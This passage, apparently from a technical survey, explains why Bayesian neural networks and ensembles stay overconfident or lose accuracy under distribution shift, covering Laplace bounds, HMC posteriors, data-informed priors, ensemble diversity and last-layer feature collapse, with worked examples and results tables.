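With two classes, one logit f is enough, and the probability of the first class is σ(f) = 1/(1 + e^(−f)). If only the last layer's weights vary, with a Gaussian distribution of mean μ and covariance Σ, and the last layer receives the feature vector φ, then the sampled logits are normally distributed with mean m = μ·φ and variance s² = φᵀΣφ.

The average of σ over a normal distribution has no exact formula. A standard approximation replaces σ with the cumulative normal curve, which has nearly the same shape and can be averaged exactly. The confidence of the average is then σ(|z|), with

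z = m / √(1 + (π/8)s²)

If all layers vary, the same formula holds approximately, with s² calculated from a linear approximation of the network around its mean weights.

Now scale the input by α. Far enough out, and ignoring constant terms, the features grow in proportion to α, so the mean becomes αm and the standard deviation becomes αs. Therefore

z(α) = αm / √(1 + (π/8)α²s²)

As α grows, the 1 under the root becomes negligible and α cancels, so the formula tends to the constant (m/s)√(8/π). The table gives the confidence for a mean logit of 4 at the original scale.

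| Scale α | One network, logit 4 | Average, s = 1 | Average, s = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.982 | 0.967 | 0.815 |
| 2 | 0.9997 | 0.993 | 0.827 |
| 5 | above 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.831 |
| 10 | above 0.9999 | 0.998 | 0.831 |
| Limit | 1 | 0.998 | 0.831 |

Averaging over weights keeps the confidence below 1, but the confidence still rises as the input moves away from the training data. If accuracy has dropped to chance (0.5) far from the data, the averaged confidence is too high by 0.50 with the narrow spread of weights and by 0.33 with the wide one.

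A wider spread lowers both the limit and the confidence on the original input. Lowering the limit to 0.55 would require s to be about eight times m, which would also lower the confidence at α = 1 to 0.55. A model can have high confidence on familiar inputs and low confidence on unfamiliar ones only if the ratio m/s is smaller in unfamiliar directions than in familiar ones, which a uniform increase in spread doesn't achieve.

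Far from the data, each sampled network is almost certain of its answer, so the average probability of a class approaches the share of networks that predict it. For normally distributed logits, the exact share is 0.99997 when m/s is 4 and 0.841 when m/s is 1, so the approximate formula slightly underestimates it in both cases. For a deep ensemble of five networks and two classes, the confidence can only approach 0.6, 0.8 or 1, depending on whether three, four or all five networks agree.

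### What the theorems guarantee

Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig (2020), in *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks*, turned this calculation into upper bounds for two-class networks. If only the last layer's weights vary, the limiting confidence is at most

σ( ‖μ‖ / √((π/8) λ_min(Σ)) )

where ‖μ‖ is the length of the mean weight vector and λ_min(Σ) is the smallest eigenvalue of the covariance, meaning the variance in the direction where the weights vary least. If all the weights vary, the bound is

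σ( ‖u‖ / (s_min(J) √((π/8) λ_min(Σ))) )

Here u is the slope of the logit in the outermost region, J is the matrix of derivatives of u with respect to the weights, and s_min(J) is its smallest singular value.

Both bounds are below 1 whenever the weights vary in every direction, a guarantee that a single network lacks. But the bounds can be too loose to keep confidence near 0.5. With ‖μ‖ = 5 and λ_min = 1, the last-layer bound is 0.9997, and with λ_min = 0.01 it is indistinguishable from 1. The bounds also apply only to confidence, not to how well it matches accuracy.

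The formula for z divides m by a positive number, so the logit keeps its sign and the averaged classifier makes the same decisions as the network at the mean weights. Any change in calibration therefore comes entirely from the confidence.

For a Laplace approximation, the width of the prior controls the trade-off. Kristiadi and colleagues proved that a wider prior lowers confidence on every input, including clean ones, and that shrinking the width to zero recovers the single network. They chose the width by rewarding correct predictions on validation images and high uncertainty on images of uniform noise. They tested the result on uniform noise multiplied by 100, using pairs of classes that are hard to tell apart.

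| Pair taken from | One network, clean | One network, noise × 100 | Last-layer Laplace, clean | Last-layer Laplace, noise × 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 99.9% | 100.0% | 79.4% | 67.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 96.3% | 98.9% | 76.4% | 50.6% |
| SVHN | 99.4% | 98.8% | 80.7% | 51.2% |
| CIFAR-100 | 94.5% | 100.0% | 66.7% | 53.5% |

The drop in mean confidence on noise is large and close to ideal in three of the four cases. Mean confidence on clean MNIST digits also drops, from 99.9% to 79.4%, although the decisions stay the same. This almost certainly means underconfidence, because networks rarely misclassify such digits. Tuning on uniform noise also made the test on scaled uniform noise easier than a test on an unexpected perturbation would be.

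The theory does not apply to more than two classes, where the results are less consistent. For noise multiplied by 2,000, last-layer Laplace had a mean confidence of 17.4% on the ten-class CIFAR-10 task, close to the ideal 10%, but 99.9% on MNIST.

The constant limit arises because the mean logit and its standard deviation both grow linearly. *An Infinite-Feature Extension for Bayesian ReLU Nets That Fixes Their Asymptotic Overconfidence* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) makes the standard deviation grow faster by adding infinitely many ReLU units, each of which switches on at its own distance from the origin and has a random output weight with mean zero. Inputs farther from the origin activate more of these units. In one dimension, the units' combined output has mean zero and variance proportional to x³, and it can be added to the output of an already trained Bayesian network.

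The mean logit still grows like α, but the standard deviation now grows like α^1.5, so their ratio shrinks towards zero and the confidence tends to 1/C for C classes. The added variance is negligible near the origin, so predictions on the training data hardly change if the data are centred and scaled to lie near the origin.

However, the convergence can be very slow. Suppose the extension adds 0.1α³ to the variance in the example with m = 4 and s = 1. The confidence is 0.966 at the original scale, rises to 0.989 at ten times that scale, then falls to 0.873 at 100 times and 0.654 at 1,000 times. A larger coefficient would make the confidence start falling at a smaller scale, but it would also increase uncertainty near the data. A guarantee about the limit is therefore of little use for an input only a few times further out than usual.

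Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved in *Know Your Limits* that four common measures of uncertainty approach fixed values as a single feature grows and the others stay constant, which might happen if someone entered one blood test in the wrong unit. The measures are the highest class probability, the variance of the class probabilities across samples, the entropy of the predictive distribution, and the mutual information used to measure epistemic uncertainty. The result covers single ReLU networks, Monte Carlo dropout and ensembles, provided that every logit of every sampled network still depends on every feature in the outermost region.

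They illustrated this with two interlocking crescents of points. Single networks, dropout and ordinary ensembles had large open areas where uncertainty stayed constant, extending away from the data. An anchored ensemble, whose training encourages its members to differ, showed much less of this. For the single network they plotted, about 6.3% of the points violated the theorem's condition.

Ulmer and Cinà conclude that such measures cannot reliably detect unfamiliar inputs. The theorem shows only that the uncertainty stops changing, which does not mean it stops at a low value. If the sampled networks split evenly between two classes far from the data, the uncertainty settles at its maximum, and a threshold would still catch the input. But ordinary training does not ensure such a split.

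### How much of this applies to images

Pixel values have a minimum and a maximum, so an image multiplied by 2,000 is no longer a valid image. Hein and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem therefore does not directly apply to images. They started from images of uniform noise and searched for the smallest scaling factor that brought the network's confidence to 99.9%. The median was 1.5 for a network trained on MNIST, 8.1 for CIFAR-10, 9.9 for CIFAR-100 and 28.1 for SVHN.

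They then clipped the scaled pixel values to the valid range. Between 98.7% and 99.9% of the resulting images, depending on the dataset, still received a confidence above 95%. The problem therefore also occurs with valid images, though rather odd ones, since at a factor of 8.1 about 88% of the pixels in a uniform noise image exceed the maximum and are set to full brightness.

Hein and colleagues also trained networks to give all classes equal probability on noise images, including the nearby images that the network misread most confidently. This raised the median factor for CIFAR-10 from 8.1 to 45.3 and cut the share of overconfident valid images to 3.4%. For SVHN, half of the valid images still got confidence above 95%. The theorem still holds for these networks, so the training can only push the overconfident area further out.

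On corrupted photographs, confidence usually falls as severity rises, although by the scaling argument it should eventually rise. As a photograph becomes badly blurred, it crosses many linear regions, and its logits can shrink along the way. Linear growth in the logits is therefore probably not the main cause of the overconfidence in the corruption benchmarks, but it does mean that ReLU networks have no built-in tendency to return to chance-level confidence. The scaling argument applies more directly to laboratory values or sensor readings without a fixed range, unless a preprocessing step caps them.

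### A nearly exact posterior under noise

The results so far use Gaussian approximations or small sets of networks, so the loss of calibration could come from the approximation. *What Are Bayesian Neural Network Posteriors Really Like?* (Izmailov, Vikram and colleagues, 2021) tested this with Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC), one of the most accurate sampling methods known. HMC treats the network's weights as the position of a particle sliding over a landscape defined by the posterior. For each sample, it gives the particle a random push, follows its motion for many small steps using the gradient over the whole training set, and then accepts or rejects the end point using a rule that corrects for simulation errors. With enough iterations, the samples follow the true posterior.

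Izmailov and colleagues used 512 specialised processors to sample the weights of a 20-layer network on CIFAR-10. Each sample took 70,248 steps, and the full set of 720 samples took more computation than 60 million ordinary passes through the training data. Even so, separate runs clearly explored different distributions for some of the weights, though they agreed well on about 91% of the predicted probabilities.

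On clean images, the HMC average had higher accuracy and log-likelihood than an ensemble of 50 networks on both CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, with a similar ECE. On the corrupted version of CIFAR-10, however, HMC was the worst of the methods tested, and under strong corruption even a single network had better accuracy and log-likelihood. At the highest level of pixelation, the HMC average classified 44% of images correctly and a single network 69%, although HMC was more than five percentage points more accurate on clean images.

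The failure is mainly in accuracy, and the ECE results were mixed. The results still matter for calibration because they show that a better approximation of the posterior would not fix the problem.

### Weights that the data never constrain

*Dangers of Bayesian Model Averaging under Covariate Shift* (Izmailov, Nicholson and colleagues, 2021) traced the failure to directions in which the training inputs never vary. The corner pixels of MNIST digits, for example, are always black, with a value of zero. The network multiplies the first-layer weight on such a pixel by zero for every training image, so the likelihood is the same whatever the weight's value. Bayes' rule multiplies the prior by the likelihood, so the posterior for that weight is identical to the prior.

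Ordinary training instead searches for the single most probable set of weights. Under a zero-mean Gaussian prior, the most probable value of an unused weight is zero. In practice, weight decay (a penalty on large weights) shrinks that weight towards zero because changing it doesn't affect the fit to the training data.

The difference doesn't affect the output as long as the corner stays black. Noise in the corner still has no effect on the trained network's output, but each posterior sample multiplies that noise by a different random weight.

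A small linear example shows the size of the effect. Suppose 100 pixels are black in every training image, the prior standard deviation of each weight is 0.3, and the noise gives each of these pixels a value of 0.5 or −0.5. The visible part of the image produces a logit of 3, and for simplicity its weights are known exactly. The noise adds a random amount to the logit, with variance

100 × 0.5² × 0.3² = 2.25

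A single trained network has zero weights on these pixels, so its confidence stays at σ(3) = 0.953. Averaging over weights gives z = 3/√(1 + (π/8) × 2.25) = 2.19, which lowers the confidence to 0.899. If the noise had a magnitude of 2, the added variance would be 36 and the averaged confidence would be 0.684.

In this example the mean logit stays at 3 while its spread grows without limit, so confidence tends to 0.5. That is desirable if the noise makes the digit unreadable. But if the noise affects only the empty corners, the digit is as readable as before, and a model that was calibrated on clean images becomes underconfident.

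The averaged decision doesn't change in this linear case, because positive and negative random weights cancel. But with a noise magnitude of 2, the random term outweighs the correct logit of 3 in about 31% of the sampled models, so those models predict the wrong class. Izmailov and colleagues make the same point about Bayesian linear regression, where breaking a pattern in the inputs greatly affects the uncertainty but not the mean prediction.

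In a deep network, the random terms pass through hidden units before they reach the output, and the errors no longer cancel. Suppose a hidden unit's input and output are both 0 on a clean image. If a random term with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.5 is added to the input, the ReLU sets the negative values to 0 and keeps the positive ones, so the average output rises to about 0.60. Many units that should output 0 now pass positive values to the next layer, and others that should be active output 0. The later layers were trained without this disturbance, so their errors can have a consistent direction across samples, and averaging over more samples does not remove them.

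Extreme noise does more damage. Izmailov and colleagues proved that, under some technical conditions, if a previously dead pixel becomes bright enough, the class that a sampled network predicts depends on its random weights and no longer on the image. The average then combines many confident but arbitrary predictions.

Dead pixels are the simplest example, but the same argument applies to any linear combination of input features that is constant in the training data. If two neighbouring pixels always have the same brightness, the data constrain the sum of their weights but not the difference. When a perturbation makes the pixels differ, that unconstrained difference can affect the network's output.

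Convolutional layers use the same weights across the whole image, so a black corner does no harm by itself. The harm depends on whether every small patch of every training image obeys the same linear relation. This explains why the type of corruption matters. Shifting a digit barely changes its small patches, whereas Gaussian noise adds variation in every direction.

Real data seldom contain directions that are perfectly constant, but nearly constant ones have a similar effect. Izmailov and colleagues checked this on MNIST by splitting the images into principal components, which are directions ordered by how much the data vary along them. Along the least variable components, the weights sampled by HMC had almost exactly the prior's spread, while those of the trained network were close to zero. The two methods were similarly robust to noise added only along the 50 most variable components.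 Noise added only along the 50 least variable ones badly hurt the HMC average but barely affected the trained network, which is strong evidence for the proposed mechanism.

### How far the accuracy falls

The table shows the accuracy of a small fully connected network on MNIST under several corruptions. Variational inference here means the common version that gives each weight its own independent spread.

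| Test images | One trained network | Variational inference | HMC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | 98.5% | 97.9% | 98.2% |
| Gaussian noise | 70.6% | 62.5% | 43.2% |
| Motion blur | 86.7% | 82.2% | 82.1% |
| Changed size | 77.6% | 70.5% | 69.5% |
| Brightness | 50.6% | 68.9% | 22.3% |
| Stripe | 34.1% | 47.7% | 34.8% |
| Edges only | 68.0% | 70.0% | 63.3% |

The three methods are almost equal on clean digits, so testing only on clean digits does not reveal the gap. HMC's losses are largest for Gaussian noise and brightness, and small for motion blur. Convolutional networks showed a similar problem. With a heavier-tailed prior, the HMC average fell to chance accuracy on bright and foggy digits, while an ensemble of ten networks stayed above 90%.

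More samples would not have fixed the low accuracy on corrupted images. Going from 10 to 1,200 HMC samples raised accuracy under impulse noise from 85.3% to 91.3% and under stripes from 28.2% to 38.0%, but accuracy under increased brightness stayed at about 23%. Unlike Monte Carlo dropout, which samples the wrong distribution, HMC represents the posterior well here, but the posterior itself gives poor predictions on the corrupted images.

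Training set size provides another check, since a smaller set leaves more directions unexplored. With 50 training images, HMC reached 53.4% accuracy on uncorrupted MNIST test digits, while the single trained network reached 66.4%. With 1,000 images, both reached about 90%.

On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, the pattern was less extreme for calibration than for accuracy. With a small convolutional network, HMC had better ECE and log-likelihood on average than a single network, but did much worse than an ensemble under strong corruption. For impulse noise and pixelation at severity 5, HMC did worse than the single network on both measures. Random weights in unused directions lower confidence, which partly offsets the effect of lost accuracy on calibration. Whether the predictions are overconfident or underconfident depends on whether accuracy or confidence falls further.

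### Why cruder methods escape

Each network in a deep ensemble has weights near zero in the unused directions. Monte Carlo dropout starts from one such network, so its weights in those directions are also small. SWAG builds its Gaussian from weights recorded late in training, after weight decay has shrunk those in the unused directions.

Variational inference only partly avoids this problem. Like HMC, it gives the weights of an always-black pixel their full prior spread. But a combination of several weights that the training data don't constrain can vary freely only if the weights are correlated, and a method that gives each weight an independent spread cannot represent correlations. This is consistent with its intermediate score under Gaussian noise.

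The cruder methods therefore do better partly because they approximate the posterior badly, as Izmailov and colleagues already suspected in the first HMC paper. Their robustness also depends on training details. Without weight decay, unused weights stay at their initial values, and in experiments, larger initial weights made networks less robust to most corruptions.

Ignoring an unused direction also has a drawback. In the example with 100 dark pixels, the trained network's confidence stays at 0.953 however bright the corners become. That confidence is appropriate if the noise there is harmless, but not if it is the first sign of a failing camera. With Izmailov and colleagues' CIFAR-10 networks, the HMC average was slightly better than an ensemble at recognising inputs from unknown classes. The chance that a random image of a house number received a lower confidence than a random CIFAR-10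 photograph was 0.881 for HMC and 0.853 for the ensemble.

### A prior fitted to the training inputs

Changing only the prior's shape or width did not help, although a different prior should help if the prior is responsible for the random weights. Izmailov and colleagues tried heavier-tailed priors and several prior widths on MNIST, and none matched a single trained network across all corruptions.

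Raising the posterior density to the power 1/T, with T below 1, concentrates the samples on the most probable weights. This "cold posterior" was only a partial remedy. In the first HMC paper, setting T = 0.001 closed the gap between the averaged predictions and those of a single network on noisy MNIST digits. The follow-up found that T = 0.01 helped with some kinds of noise but worsened performance on images with altered brightness or added stripes, with little benefit on average.

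The more targeted proposal, called EmpCov, takes its shape from the training inputs. It gives the first-layer weights the prior

p(w) = N(0, αC + εI)

where C is the covariance matrix of the inputs, α is now a constant that sets the overall scale, and ε is a small positive number. Along a direction in which the inputs have variance v, the prior variance is αv + ε. Weights can therefore vary freely where the data vary and hardly at all where the data are constant. For convolutional layers, C is the covariance of small image patches. The prior uses the training images but not their labels.

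In the example with 100 dark pixels, suppose ε reduces the prior standard deviation from 0.3 to 0.01. The noise then adds a variance of 0.0025 instead of 2.25, and the averaged confidence stays at 0.953.

For a convolutional network on MNIST, the new prior raised HMC's accuracy from 32.7% to 58.3% under Gaussian noise and from 90.7% to 96.5% under impulse noise. On corrupted CIFAR-10 images, HMC with this prior was the only version that consistently matched deep ensembles in log-likelihood and ECE. So the mechanism affects calibration as well as accuracy, and correcting it makes HMC's nearly exact posterior perform about as well as deep ensembles, which need only ten ordinary training runs.

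EmpCov did not help much with brightness or fog on MNIST, and it made stripes slightly worse. Brightness and fog change the average value of the pixels. If every pixel rises by c, every output of a convolutional filter shifts by c times the sum of the filter's weights. A large negative shift can make all the outputs negative, and the ReLU then sets them to zero. Izmailov and colleagues proposed a second prior that keeps the sum of each filter's weights close to zero. This prior greatly improved accuracy under brightness and fog but did not help with Gaussian noise.

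Each prior thus protects against a particular kind of damage, which the designer has to anticipate. HMC with EmpCov still did worse than a single network on CIFAR-10 images with reduced contrast. EmpCov can also hurt performance when the training data contain a misleading pattern. In one test, ten pixels perfectly encoded the class during training but not at test time. These pixels varied a lot in the training images, so EmpCov allowed them large weights. The fully connected network's accuracy fell from 90.8% with the ordinary prior to 87.0% with EmpCov, and its log-likelihood fell from −0.60 to −1.15.

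The HMC experiments also leave out data augmentation, which is standard in ordinary training but does not fit straightforwardly into the Bayesian formula. Training on noisy copies of the images would add variation along the directions in which the original images are constant, giving the data some influence over the unused weights. The gap might therefore be smaller for models trained on such copies, at least for the kinds of noise the copies contain.

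## Which weights are sampled, and why the samples agree when they are wrong

Sampling from a nearly exact posterior does badly under noise because it draws weights that ordinary training would have kept near zero. Methods that need less compute mostly avoid those weights, but their samples often agree on a wrong answer. Disagreement can appear only between the networks that a method samples. If every sampled network gives a blurred cat a 0.9 probability of being a dog, the average is also 0.9, even if many other networks that fit the training data equally well would have recognised the cat.

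### One basin or several

Training starts from random weights and adjusts them to reduce the loss until they settle in a basin, a region of weight space around one trained solution. Monte Carlo dropout, the Laplace approximation, SWAG and variational inference usually sample within one basin. A deep ensemble can sample several basins because each of its networks starts from different random weights. MultiSWAG combines the two approaches by fitting a SWAG Gaussian around each of several separately trained networks.

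A perturbation can push every sample in a basin towards the same wrong answer. Suppose a network tells cats from dogs by a texture score t and a shape score s, both equal to 1 for every clean cat and −1 for every clean dog. The logit for "cat" is at + bs. A texture-based solution has a = 3 and b = 1, while a shape-based solution has a = 1 and b = 3. Both give a clean cat a logit of 4, so clean images can't tell them apart. (In a deep network, the two solutions could lie in separate basins.)

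Noise then ruins the texture of a cat photograph, changing t to −1 and leaving s at 1. The texture-based logit drops to −3 + 1 = −2, which gives "dog". Sampling a and b around the texture-based solution, each with a standard deviation of 0.5, produces logits with a mean of −2 and a standard deviation of 0.71. About 99.8% of these samples give "dog", because they all rely mainly on texture. The shape-based logit is −1 + 3 = 2, which still gives "cat".

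| Models in the average | Probability of "cat", clean | Probability of "dog", noisy |
|---|---|---|
| Texture-based solution alone | 0.98 | 0.88 |
| Many samples around the texture-based solution | 0.98 | 0.86 |
| Nine texture-based networks, one shape-based | 0.98 | 0.80 |
| Equal numbers of both | 0.98 | 0.50 |

Sampling within the basin barely lowers the confidence in the wrong answer, and more samples would only give a more precise estimate of the 0.86. Sampling across basins lowers that confidence a lot if training finds both solutions about equally often, but not by much if nine runs out of ten rely on texture.

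*Quantification of Uncertainty with Adversarial Models* (Schweighofer, Aichberger and colleagues, 2023) explains why separate training runs may end up with similar solutions. Gradient descent first learns the input attributes that correlate most strongly with the label, since these reduce the error fastest. Those attributes create a large basin that most runs end up in, and training almost never finds solutions further away. If several attributes explain the labels, gradient descent tends to use all of them, so networks with different starting weights can have the same weaknesses.

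The number of networks in an ensemble also limits how much they can disagree. *Position* (Aldomà, Gurbindo and Brando, 2026) shows that combining M networks can add at most log M to the entropy of the prediction. For five networks that is 2.3 bits, whereas a uniform guess among ImageNet's 1,000 classes has an entropy of about 10 bits. The paper also points out that an ensemble measures disagreement among the hypotheses it contains and cannot detect that others are missing.

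Ensembles can fall far short of this limit. In the CIFAR-10 test at severity 5 by Zamyatin and colleagues, the epistemic part of the entropy was 0.176 for four separately trained networks. The limit for four networks is ln 4, or about 1.39, so the ensemble reached about 13% of it. Four dropout passes reached about 6%. The ensemble was still badly overconfident, so the problem was too little disagreement between its networks, not the limit.

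### Sleep recordings from other animals and laboratories

Sørensen, Richter and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Bayesian deep learning for robust biomedical time-series classification under distribution shift*, compared how well single-basin and multi-basin methods label each four-second window of rodent brain and muscle signals as waking, REM sleep or non-REM sleep. They trained on 169 day-long recordings of ordinary laboratory mice and tested on 36 more, then on five shifted cohorts. One cohort had 28 recordings of mice with narcolepsy. The other four, from three outside laboratories, had 22 recordings in total, from ordinary mice, mutant mice and rats. One of the three signal channels was also of a different type in the outside recordings.

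They used two architectures: U-Sleep, which is fully convolutional, and CNN-GRU, which adds a recurrent layer. The nine methods included several variants of those already described. Stochastic weight averaging (SWA) uses the centre of the SWAG Gaussian as a single network, and MultiSWA averages the predictions of several such networks. Variational gradient descent learns the centre of a Gaussian whose width is fixed in advance. Langevin dynamics is the form of MCMC that uses noisy gradients. Single-basin sampling methods drew 30 samples, multi-basin methods combined ten separately trained networks, and MultiSWAG drew 30 samples around each of the ten.

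The table gives the average over the five shifted cohorts, in percent. The first two rows are baselines.

| Method | U-Sleep, Brier | U-Sleep, ECE | CNN-GRU, Brier | CNN-GRU, ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single network | 24.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| Temperature scaling | 23.9 | 7.2 | 21.0 | 7.1 |
| Last-layer Laplace | 24.2 | 7.7 | 21.5 | 7.1 |
| SWA | 21.7 | 6.3 | 21.2 | 7.1 |
| SWAG | 19.8 | 5.5 | 19.5 | 7.0 |
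| Variational gradient descent | 25.7 | 8.1 | 18.8 | 7.6 |
| Variational inference | 22.6 | 10.0 | 20.2 | 8.2 |
| Langevin dynamics | 19.4 | 6.2 | 19.7 | 6.7 |
| Deep ensemble | 16.2 | 4.7 | 18.7 | 6.6 |
| MultiSWA | 16.6 | 4.4 | 20.9 | 7.2 |
| MultiSWAG | 16.5 | 4.8 | 19.3 | 7.2 |

With U-Sleep, all three multi-basin methods clearly beat all the single-basin ones. The deep ensemble cut the Brier score by a third, from 24.2 to 16.2. Part of that gain came from accuracy, which rose from 84.6% to 89.0%. The size of the gain is uncertain because single U-Sleep networks varied a lot between training runs (the 95% interval for their Brier score was 24.2 ± 6.7). On familiar mice the ensemble's ECE was 2.1%, no better than the single network's 1.7%, so its calibration advantage appeared only under shift.

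With CNN-GRU, the difference between single-basin and multi-basin methods almost disappears. The ensemble still has the best Brier score, but variational gradient descent, a single-basin method, is only 0.1 behind. MultiSWA does worse than four of the single-basin methods. ECE is between 6.6% and 8.2% for every method. Sørensen and colleagues' conclusion that multi-basin methods are consistently more robust seems too strong for calibration with this architecture.

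Sampling within each basin may help a little. SWAG had a better Brier score than SWA with both architectures, and MultiSWAG had a better score than MultiSWA. But MultiSWAG did not consistently beat the plain ensemble, so Sørensen and colleagues suggest that much of the benefit comes from averaging across basins.

Last-layer Laplace had the same accuracy and calibration as the single network, to every reported digit, on both familiar and shifted recordings. The training set had about 3.5 million labelled windows, so the last layer's weights probably varied very little between samples.

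Calibration plots for the individual cohorts showed that averaging often reduced overconfidence but made some methods underconfident. The paper does not name these methods, but variational inference is the most likely candidate. With U-Sleep, variational inference was right on 94.4% of familiar windows and had an ECE of 7.3%. Because confidence cannot exceed 100%, overconfidence can account for at most 5.6 points of that error, so at least 1.7 points must come from underconfidence. On the shifted cohorts, its predictions had more than twice the entropy of the single network's but were almost equally accurate.

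Methods that were better at detecting shifted recordings were not always better calibrated. Spindle, an older sleep-scoring system, was the best at detecting them, but its ECE under shift was 8.9%, worse than that of either single network. The chance that a random shifted recording had higher average entropy than a random familiar one was 0.88 for Spindle, 0.81 for the ensembles and 0.72 to 0.75 for single networks. None of the methods clearly improved on single networks at finding windows that two human scorers had labelled differently. A plausible reason is that such windows are often ambiguous in themselves, and sampling more networks doesn't change that.

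These shifts are natural, so the study complements tests with artificial noise. But laboratory, equipment, genotype and species often changed together, so the study cannot separate their effects or show how calibration depends on the severity of the shift.

### Ensembles whose members hardly differ

BatchEnsemble shows what happens when the members of an ensemble share most of their weights. Member i multiplies each entry of a shared weight matrix W by the matching entry of a small correction:

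W_i = W ∘ (r_i s_iᵀ)

Here r_i and s_i are learned vectors and ∘ means entry-by-entry multiplication. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, four members need about 1.01 million weights, while four separate networks need 4 million.

The saving restricts how the members can differ, because each one can only rescale whole rows and columns of W and cannot change one connection independently. Zamyatin and colleagues prove that the weight combinations available to BatchEnsemble have measure zero among those available to a deep ensemble, so a randomly chosen combination would almost never be one of them. This alone doesn't make the members similar, because even a tiny set can contain very different networks. Stronger evidence comes from measurements on a small network trained on MNIST, where the members almost never gave different answers, even on corrupted digits or pictures of clothing,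 and their weight vectors pointed in nearly the same direction.

On CIFAR-10 at severity 5, the epistemic part of BatchEnsemble's entropy was 0.008, compared with 0.176 for the deep ensemble. A variant that rescales the entries of each convolution kernel raised it to 0.039 and lowered ECE from 0.308 to 0.275, but accuracy fell from 54.7% to 52.1%. The networks were smaller and trained for less time than in the original BatchEnsemble work, which reported better results, so larger versions may be more diverse. BatchEnsemble mostly saved memory, since training still took 61 minutes, compared with 75 for the deep ensemble.

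Networks that share no weights can also end up too similar. In *Uncertainty Quantification for AI-Driven Crash Simulation Surrogates*, Chavare (2026) trained ten networks on 85 simulated crashes to predict how a steel bumper beam deforms in a frontal impact, given the thickness of its two components. For five held-out designs, Chavare measured how often, over 101 time steps, the true displacement of one point on the beam lay within two standard deviations of the ensemble's mean. For a well-calibrated normal distribution, the displacement should fall in that range about 95% of the time.

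The ensemble's bands contained the true value only 42% of the time. Nine of the ten networks had test errors between 2.45% and 2.50%. On two designs, the networks agreed so closely that the bands were only 2.4 and 3.7 mm wide, but they shared a bias, and the bands contained the true value at just 5% and 6% of the time steps.

Coverage was higher on the other three designs, at 65% to 67%, largely because the tenth network had trained badly and disagreed with the rest, not because the networks had found several good explanations of the data. If nine networks agree exactly and one differs by a distance d, the standard deviation is 0.3d and the band is 1.2d wide. A difference of 9 mm can therefore produce a band of about 11 mm, roughly the width on those designs.

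Monte Carlo dropout with learned dropout rates covered the truth at every time step, but its bands were wider (13.8 mm on average, compared with 7.7 mm) and its mean error was larger (4.5%, compared with 2.9%). Full coverage from a nominal 95% band suggests the method was too cautious, although five crashes are too few to be sure. Because the test used new designs of the same kind rather than perturbed inputs, it shows that agreement between networks can be misleading even without a large shift.

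In *Localising Dropout Variance in Twin Networks*, Doyle (2025) found that an ensemble's disagreement may be informative only in some conditions. A twin network estimates how a treatment would affect an individual. A shared encoder turns the person's data into features for two output heads, one of which predicts the outcome with the treatment and the other without it. On three synthetic datasets, Doyle measured the rank correlation between the spread of the samples and the error, where 1 means that a larger spread always goes with a larger error and 0 means that they are unrelated.

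| Shift | Monte Carlo dropout | Ensemble of five |
|---|---|---|
| Strong | 0.45 | 0.83 |
| Moderate | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| Mild | 0.42 | 0.04 |

Doyle's explanation is that the five networks learn different functions where data are sparse, but converge to nearly the same function when the shift is weaker. Dropout adds randomness whether or not training has converged, so it retains a moderate signal. This fits the crash results, but the experiment doesn't isolate the strength of the shift, because the formula for the outcome also differed between datasets. Doyle also describes the middle dataset as strongly shifted in one passage and moderately shifted in another.

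Intervals can also be miscalibrated when the ranking is useful. The raw dropout intervals had calibration errors of 0.104 under strong shift and 0.130 under mild shift. Dropout's constant randomness can also be unhelpful, as in the one-dimensional experiment, where its band was as wide near the data as far from them.

### Sampling only the last layer

Many practical methods keep most of the network fixed and sample only its last layer. The fixed layers turn an input x into a feature vector φ(x), and sample s multiplies it by its own weight matrix W_s to get the logits. Feature collapse occurs when the fixed layers map different inputs to nearly the same features. If a perturbed image x′ has exactly the features of a familiar image x, then

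W_s φ(x′) = W_s φ(x)

for every sample. The perturbed image gets the same average prediction and the same spread as the familiar one, however many samples one draws. A wider distribution for W_s would make the model less certain about both images, including the familiar one.

This is harmful when the familiar image with the same features belongs to a different class. If the network gives a blurred cat the features of a clean cat, the answer is right and the high confidence is appropriate, which is the goal of robustness training. But if the blurred cat gets the features of a clean dog, the answer is wrong and the last layer has no information that could reveal the error. This may help explain why last-layer dropout was about as badly calibrated as a single network on corrupted CIFAR-10 images.

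In *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured a closely related overlap, but for unknown classes instead of corrupted images. They trained a linear classifier on features from ImageNet networks to separate familiar from unfamiliar inputs, using examples of both. Because this classifier had unfamiliar examples that a real detector would lack, any remaining error suggests that the features themselves overlap. On a difficult set of unknown classes, more than 5% error remained even for a very large network pretrained on internet-scale data. A nonlinear classifier might separate the features better, so this is only an estimate of the overlap.

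The problem was much worse in a small network that Li and colleagues trained only on aeroplanes, cats and trucks. When they showed it dogs, the features overlapped heavily with those of cats. A detector based on distance in feature space scored 0.537, where 0.5 is chance. Nothing in the network's training had rewarded features that distinguish cats from dogs.

Doyle provides more direct evidence about where the spread arises, by applying dropout to the encoder and the output heads separately. On the strongly shifted synthetic data, the rank correlation with error was 0.53 for the encoder's variance and −0.05 for the heads'. On records of real twins, with the training sample deliberately biased, the encoder's variance was 0.0039 higher on unfamiliar cases, while the heads' was only 0.00003 higher, which is indistinguishable from zero. The heads' variance still ranked the errors on the twins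 data well (0.85).

### Why disagreement can shrink with more data or larger networks

More training data normally narrows the posterior. This is desirable for familiar inputs, but it can also remove disagreement between samples about unfamiliar ones. Li and colleagues showed this with a last-layer Laplace approximation on fixed ImageNet features, trained to distinguish aeroplanes, dogs and trucks. As they added training images, the posterior contracted and the model got worse at detecting unfamiliar inputs, until it performed almost the same as a single network. They argue that with unlimited data the posterior would collapse completely, even though unfamiliar inputs would still exist.

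That argument works best for a last layer whose features all vary in the training data, and it does not hold for every weight in a full network. For example, the weight on a pixel that is black in every training image keeps its prior spread however large the training set is. More data therefore removes disagreement between samples in the directions in which the training data vary, and a perturbation along those directions can still produce a confident error.

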